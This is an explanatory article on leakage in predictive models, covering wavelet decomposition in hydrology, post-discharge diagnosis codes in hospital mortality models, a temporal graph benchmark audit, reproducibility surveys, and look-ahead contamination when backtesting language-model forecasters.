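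Many modellers decompose the whole series before splitting the components into a part for fitting and a part for testing. As with a centred average, a component's value on one day may then depend on later days. Quilty (2018), in *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework*, gives an example with a short wavelet filter where calculating a component for period 16 requires the original series up to period 19.

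Niyogi (2023), in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, decomposed India's summer monsoon rainfall for 1871 to 1901, then for 1871 to 1902, and then for 1871 to 1903. Each added year visibly changed a component's values for earlier years, although the rainfall in those years was the same.

Quilty's thesis, part of which also appeared as a 2018 journal article with Jan Adamowski, estimates that about 90% of wavelet forecasting papers on water (191 of 210) used a type of transform with this fault. To measure its effect, Quilty forecast Montreal's water demand a day ahead with two versions of the same model. Both used the same wavelet filter and number of components, but only one version's components contained later data. The scores below are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

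| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Repeating the latest value | 0.844 |
| Best model without wavelets | 0.894 |
| Wavelets using past data only | 0.916 |
| Wavelets using later data | 0.940 |

The last two scores are close because one of them averages two very different results. The version with later data made almost no errors for most of the test period, then failed badly on the most recent days, for which the later values it needed did not exist. Without those days, its score would have been close to 1. A forecaster always works at the end of the series, so those days are the best guide to how the model would perform in use.

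The corrected wavelet model still beat the best model without wavelets. Some of that advantage may be luck, because Quilty tried thousands of combinations and appears to have picked the best by their results on the test data.

Other evidence is mixed on whether decomposition helps when it uses only past data. In *Time series forecasting with a prior wavelet-based denoising step*, Bašta (2018) found that removing noise with wavelets first does not generally improve forecasts. *A Novel Framework for Significant Wave Height Prediction* (2025) cites work in which machine-learning models were not significantly better than simple regression after researchers corrected the leakage.

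Splitting the series before decomposing each part does not solve the problem, because the components in the test part are still calculated using later test values, which the forecaster would not have had. The modeller has to repeat the decomposition for each forecast, using only the data available when that forecast is made. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) describes several ways to do this, such as decomposing a moving window of recent values. Another way is to extend the series with a simple forecast before decomposing it, much as seasonal adjustment programs do.

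The modeller should also fit the model to components calculated in this way. Otherwise the model will be fitted to values in the middle of a series, which later data have made more accurate, but will forecast from less accurate values at the end. Niyogi solves this by keeping only the last value from each successive decomposition and joining these values into a new series. Adding another year then leaves the earlier values unchanged. This is similar to fitting a model to first published figures when only such figures will be available for forecasting.

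Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *VMDNet* that decomposing the entire series before fitting is still common in electricity forecasting. Their model decomposes each 336-hour input window on its own. When they forecast Polish electricity demand up to 336 hours ahead, removing the decomposition raised the mean squared error by 7.8%, from 0.231 to 0.249. But the benefit of decomposition depended on processing each component separately. When they merged the components before the final stage, the error was 0.274, worse than with no decomposition.

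## What happens when a model is tested on information it would not have had

One of Quilty's wavelet models scored high because its inputs contained later data. This is an example of leakage, which means building or testing a predictive model with information that would not be available when someone uses the model. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. It can also lead researchers to prefer the wrong model or recommend one that nobody can use.

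### A formal definition

In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman define leakage as the introduction of information about the outcome that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". For a forecast, the main condition concerns time. If a modeller makes a prediction at time q, and a value x becomes available at time a(x), the model may use x only if

a(x) ≤ q

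This is ex-ante availability extended to every value in every case, including the past cases used to fit the model and their outcomes. Suppose a bank wants to predict on 1 January 2026 which borrowers will default within a year. It can't learn from loans it made in July 2025, because it doesn't yet know whether those borrowers will default within their first year. The latest loans with known outcomes date from the beginning of January 2025. A test that fits the model to every loan made before 2026 would use defaults that had not happened by that date.

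To avoid leakage, Kaufman and colleagues recommend making clear in the data which values are legitimate, and then keeping learning separate from prediction. Everything the model takes from data has to come from the cases set aside for learning. This includes the coefficients, the choice of predictors and the averages used to fill in missing values. The bank breaks this separation if it fills in missing incomes with the average for all its borrowers, including those in the test, even when every individual income was known in time.

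### Why a holdout sample does not reveal leakage

Modellers usually set aside a random part of the data, fit the model to the rest and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. This is a good way to detect a model that has fitted coincidences, because most coincidences in one part of the data will be absent from the other. But a predictor that became available too late to be used in a real prediction has the same relationship to the outcome in both parts. The model therefore does well on the test and fails only when someone uses it to make real predictions.

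Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients die. By the time the hospital closes their records, half of the patients who died and 1% of those who survived have a code for cardiac arrest. A model that uses this code will predict a risk of death of about 50% for patients who have it and about 1% for everyone else. Both figures will hold up in a random holdout sample. But on the day of admission nobody has the code yet, so the model will predict a risk of about 1% for every patient, about half the true average.

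A common measure of such a model's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, the AUC is about 0.75 on the holdout sample and 0.5 on the day of admission.

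*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper about software for detecting leakage, gives a similar example using simulated data on 40 people, each measured three times. A model whose predictors were random noise had an AUC of 0.54. Adding a predictor calculated from each person's own outcomes raised the AUC to 0.92. Both tests kept all of a person's measurements in the same part of the data, which was a sound way to split it but did not reveal the leakage.

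### Diagnosis codes and deaths in hospital

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases, largely for billing. Staff can revise the codes during a patient's stay and finalise them only after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary patient who arrives with abdominal pain, is diagnosed with appendicitis, then develops septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. The final record contains all of this, but early in the stay staff could have recorded only the pain.

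To see how well such codes would appear to predict death, the researchers used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Boston. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019, about 2% of which ended in death. They fitted three types of model using only the diagnosis codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or medication. The AUC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. These scores were higher than those of published models that used the same data and much more of each patient's record.

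The test was otherwise careful. The researchers split the admissions by date, fitted the models to the earlier ones and excluded from the test any patient who also appeared in the fitting data. Splitting by date ensures that the models are fitted to older cases than those they predict, but it doesn't remove codes added to a test patient's record after death.

The most influential codes explain the accuracy. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. A less obvious code, for superficial injury to the cornea, was the 17th most important predictor in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may have indicated a low risk of death.

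They then looked at how often other researchers had used these codes. Among 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, selected by citations per year, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission. Of those, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as predictors. According to the documentation for both databases, these codes are produced after discharge.

The study does not show how much accuracy the models would lose without leakage, because the researchers did not fit a version using only codes known at the time. Doctors can diagnose a broken leg or a burn soon after the patient arrives, so some of the accuracy was probably legitimate. The 37 published models may also have relied on the codes to very different degrees. The researchers suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence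 of this.

A predictive model can use some diagnosis codes. A diabetes code from an earlier admission was known before the current admission began, provided nobody has changed it since in a dispute with an insurer. American hospitals also mark which conditions were present on admission, but coders add this mark after assigning the codes. The mark records when the condition existed, which is useful for explaining a death. It doesn't show when the hospital had the code, so it doesn't identify which codes a model can use.

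### The same models with and without leakage

A recent audit of a machine-learning benchmark makes the comparison that was missing from the hospital study. The Temporal Graph Benchmark is a collection of datasets of dated interactions, such as users listening to music or countries trading with one another. One task is to predict how someone's future activity will be divided, for example among genres of music. Some methods predict this from the individual interactions, while others use past "labels", which summarize earlier activity in the same form as the outcome.

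Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, give each label two dates: when a model has to predict it, and when all the activity it summarises has finished. To be free of leakage, a test must base each forecast only on earlier interactions and on labels that are already complete when the forecast is made. None of the four datasets for the node affinity task met that condition.

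According to the documentation for three of them, each label covered the week after its date. The auditors compared the labels with the interactions and found that each one covered a single day, about five days after its date. The testing procedure gave each label to the model in time for the next day's forecast. On a Monday, a model forecasting the coming Saturday's activity could therefore already have summaries of that Monday to Friday.

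The fourth dataset contains annual trade between countries, and every transaction in a year has the same date. The procedure gave methods all of a year's trade before they forecast that year. A method that just added up the trade got a perfect score of 1.

Wang and colleagues corrected the procedure and repeated the tests. The table shows the results for two versions of NAVIS, the leading method. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a forecast ranks the largest true categories near the top.

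| Dataset | Labels, original test | Labels, corrected | Interactions, original test | Interactions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.998 | 0.863 |
| Music genres | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Reddit posts | 0.569 | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.513 | 0.439 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

The version whose inputs leaked information originally scored higher on every dataset. After the correction, its advantage disappeared on the trade data and reversed on the three daily datasets, although the new differences for Reddit and cryptocurrency were tiny. Someone choosing a method from the published scores would have picked the wrong version for all three daily datasets.

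The leak also made recent information look too valuable. Under the corrected test, the score for repeating the latest label fell by 13–17%, while the score for a slow-moving average of past labels fell by 3–9%. The leak had supplied the label from the day before the one being forecast. Without it, the forecaster had to predict several days further ahead, and people's long-term habits were a better guide.

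The researchers kept NAVIS's original settings, which its developers had chosen using the leaky test, so retuning might raise its corrected scores a little. They applied the correction both when fitting the models and when testing them. A model fitted with leaked labels learns to rely on them, so correcting only the test would have exaggerated the drop in scores.

### Leakage in published research

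Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews by researchers who had found errors in their own field's prediction studies. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest count on their Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields, as of May 2024.

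The count doesn't show how common leakage is, since it includes only fields where someone looked for it. It probably also misses errors, because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code. Many of the errors also have little to do with time. The survey divides leakage into eight types, including having no separate test data, using the same case in both the training and test data, and choosing predictors by their performance on the test data. Only nine of the 41 reviews report either temporal leakage or predictors that the model should not have had. One of those nine, on predicting court decisions, accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

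Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicts high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it. A doctor won't have that information for a new patient who has not been diagnosed, and if the patient already takes the drugs, there is little left to predict.

They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several studies had claimed that complex machine-learning models were far more accurate than logistic regression. Twelve studies had tested their predictions on separate data and published all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that had claimed an advantage for complex models.

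One of the four studies had filled in missing values using the fitting and test data together, so the test data influenced the data used for fitting. Two others reused the resulting dataset. The fourth used predictors that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the studies. In the other, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

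Leakage had raised the logistic regressions' scores too, but it raised the complex models' scores more, so the comparison was wrong as well as the individual scores. The older regressions had been designed to explain past wars, so nobody had tuned them for prediction. Once the leakage was removed, they predicted about as well as models built for prediction.

### How to check for leakage

The most direct check is to find out when each value became available. Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to fix the moment of prediction first, then check whether staff would have known each candidate predictor's value by then. For hospital records, they recommend using the time at which the system stored the value, because other timestamps often describe something else. Someone who knows how the data were produced usually has to help, since researchers can rarely tell from a column's name when staff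 filled it in.

Documentation can be wrong, as it was for the benchmark. The auditors checked it by comparing each label with the interactions on the days around it. In two of the datasets, only one day had activity from every labeled user, so the labels had to describe that day.

Once the dates are known, the modeller can rebuild the dataset as it stood at each forecast origin, as economists do with data vintages. But if the source kept only the final values, as MIMIC did with its diagnosis codes, the modeller has to leave the field out or use an older value that was certainly available.

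An unusually strong predictor is another warning sign, and so is a model that does far better than experts or earlier models. Korkmaz's software scans for predictors that are suspiciously closely related to the outcome. Such a scan would probably find the code for brain death but might miss the code for an injured cornea, and removing a few obvious codes could leave many weaker leaks in place. A strong predictor can also be legitimate, as yesterday's temperature is for predicting today's. A predictor's strength therefore doesn't prove a leak, but it is a reason to check when the predictor became available.

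The most convincing check is to run the model on live cases before anyone acts on its predictions. A hospital could have the model score new patients on the day they arrive, hide the scores from the doctors so that they don't affect treatment, and compare them with what happens later. If the model relies on a code that doesn't exist yet, this will be obvious on the first day. The drawback is the wait for outcomes, which is short for deaths in hospital but may be years for heart disease.

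### What reporting guidelines ask

PROBAST, one of two documents that guide much of the medical research on prediction, is a set of questions for judging whether a prediction study is likely to be biased. One question is whether all the predictors are available when people are meant to use the model. A reviewer who answered it properly would have rejected the final diagnosis codes. Other questions are whether the researchers assessed the predictors without knowing the outcome, and whether the interval between measuring the predictors and determining the outcome was appropriate.

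TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what authors should report, including the definition of each predictor and how and when they measured it. This helps, but an author could accurately report when a nurse took a blood sample without telling readers that the result arrived a day later. Ramadan and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in their study and recommend that authors also briefly state where each group of variables came from, when its values became available and how that fits the model's intended use.

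Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form for any field that uses machine learning. Researchers must justify each predictor or group of predictors, the separation between fitting and test data, and the choice of test cases. The form would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war studies if the authors had filled it in correctly. But readers can't verify the answers without the code and data, and authors who don't understand leakage may sincerely report that there is none.

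### Language models tested on past events

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Researchers now use such models to forecast political events, share prices and court decisions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that testing them on future events can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, which means asking about a past event as though it had not happened yet. If the event took place before the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text used to train it, the answer may be in the training data.

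Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, to distinguish it from leakage through the predictors. A researcher can delete the column of diagnosis codes from a hospital dataset. A language model has no such column to delete, because whatever the training text revealed about the outcome is spread across billions of parameters that also encode legitimate knowledge.

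A model can learn about an outcome from training text that doesn't contain the test question. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) discusses a headline about Kodak. News archives contain both original announcements and later articles about the market's reaction. A model trained on both can associate the announcement of a loan with the later jump in the share price.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 wants to test a model on whether various ministers will resign before 2030. The answer is known only for ministers who have already resigned, so the researcher leaves out the others, and every question of this type in the test has the answer yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends using only questions for which the researcher could confirm any of the possible answers at the time of the test.

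### Measuring what the model already knew

The usual check compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, researchers suspect leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the older questions.

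A model's accuracy likely declines as questions move further past its training cutoff, even without leakage, because its knowledge goes out of date. A model trained on text up to December has legitimate and useful background for a question about January, but less for one about August. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this decline from leakage, however many questions the researcher asks. Equal accuracy before and after the cutoff doesn't prove that a test was free of leakage either.

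They also show why a little leakage can matter a lot. Suppose a model would honestly give an event a probability of 40%, and the event happens. The squared error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a trace of the answer in its training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error is only 0.09. Half the information has removed three quarters of the error. In general, if leakage moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, it removes this share of the squared error:

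1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Leaked information reduces a model's error most on questions where its forecast would otherwise have been badly wrong. A leaky test therefore overstates the model's accuracy most on the surprising events that are hardest to forecast.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the same model on text that was almost identical, except that one copy's text included invented news stories with the answers to forecasting questions and the other's had the same stories with the answers removed. The copy trained with the answers had a squared error about 0.01 lower with one story per question and 0.063 lower with 64. With 64 stories, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted the general pattern well but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the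 planted answers.

One proposed way to check whether a model with secret training data has seen the answers is to look for a sudden drop in its accuracy at the training cutoff. Background knowledge should go out of date gradually, whereas answers stop appearing in the training data at the cutoff. Another method is to compare the model with one that could not have seen the answers but whose knowledge ages in a similar way.

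Using these methods, they found clear evidence of leakage in one recent model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage in squared error over forecasts that related models had made before the events fell by 0.078 at its cutoff of December 2025. This estimate is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the drop was smaller and not significant when GPT-5.5 was compared with other companies' models. The other models showed no significant leakage at the dates tested, but most of these tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more, so they can't show that the models had no leakage.

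Comparing a newer model with an older one can make other differences between them look like leakage. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four tests to separate reasoning from memory in currency forecasts. One compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training ended. If GPT-4o does better, it may have seen the outcomes, but it may also be a better model with more recent background knowledge. Zhang and Stadie found an apparent leakage effect of 0.055 when they compared a much newer model with GPT-3.5, but no significant effect when they used a better-matched comparison.

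### Reducing leakage in language models

One solution is to train a model only on text from before the forecast. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text up to a given year. It uses them to predict share returns from news headlines, checks whether a model trained on later text adds anything to the prediction, and concludes that look-ahead inflates performance. This approach follows the definition of leakage most closely, but it requires a new model for every cutoff. It also can't show how well an existing commercial model forecasts, because the researcher has to replace that model.

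Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, instead examine the explanation that a model gives for its forecast. They split it into separate claims, find the earliest date at which each claim was publicly known and estimate how much each one influenced the forecast. Their measure is the share of that influence that comes from claims dated after the supposed time of the forecast. They tested three models on 1,942 past questions:

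| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Web search limited to earlier dates | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| The same search, with claims checked and replaced | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Limiting the search by date made leakage worse. Website owners update old pages, and search engines sometimes record the wrong date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a subtler example. A search restricted to earlier dates returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article contained no later facts, but its appearance in the results reflected the importance the subject gained on 6 January 2021.

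Checking the claims cut leakage by 83–89% compared with search alone, and reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The loss was much greater for some tasks. When Qwen3.5-35B ranked companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, it scored 0.724 with search, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but 73% of the influence on its rankings came from leaked claims. With checking, its score fell to 0.613. For Supreme Court decisions, the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818.

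Zhang and colleagues treat these falls as a measure of how much of the original accuracy came from leakage. This is persuasive for the share returns, since nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic. It is less certain elsewhere, because the checking may also remove legitimate evidence. The measure also covers only what the model writes down, so it would miss a forecast that was influenced by the known outcome but supported with claims that were all available in time.

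In *TEMPO* (2026), Zhang and Stadie train a model to avoid using information from after a given date. The model produces several answers to each practice question. If any answer contains a claim from after the date, the training rewards answers only for having fewer such claims. It rewards accuracy only when no answer contains one. Across two models and three tasks, the share of such claims was 2–13% when the models were only instructed to avoid them and 0.6–3.7% after training. The earlier method of checking claims achieved a lower share than training in five of the six combinations of model and task, but it requires repeated searches and checks for each forecast, which the trained model does not need.

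The two papers report different effects of date-limited search. In the first, it increased leakage in every model. In *TEMPO*, it increased leakage for an older Qwen model on all three tasks, but for Qwen3.5-35B it reduced the leakage rate from 12.7% to 6.8% on share returns and from 11.9% to 3.7% on athletes' salaries. This may be partly because *TEMPO* counts all claims equally, while the first paper weights them by their influence on the forecast. A few leaked claims could dominate a forecast even if they made up a small share of its claims. Both papers find that a date filter leaves some leakage.

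Asking for the forecast before the event is more secure than any of these methods. This also applies to forecasting models such as Chronos-2, which are trained on large collections of numerical series. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes how leakage can help such a model even if it has never seen the test series. For example, bus passenger numbers in its training data may reveal what happened to the same city's metro in the same weeks. TS-Arena therefore runs a public competition in which models forecast electricity prices, demand and generation up to three days ahead. Each model must submit its forecast before the next value exists, usually within 15 minutes or an hour. The system also keeps the original data when the source later corrects them, so anyone can see what data the models had.
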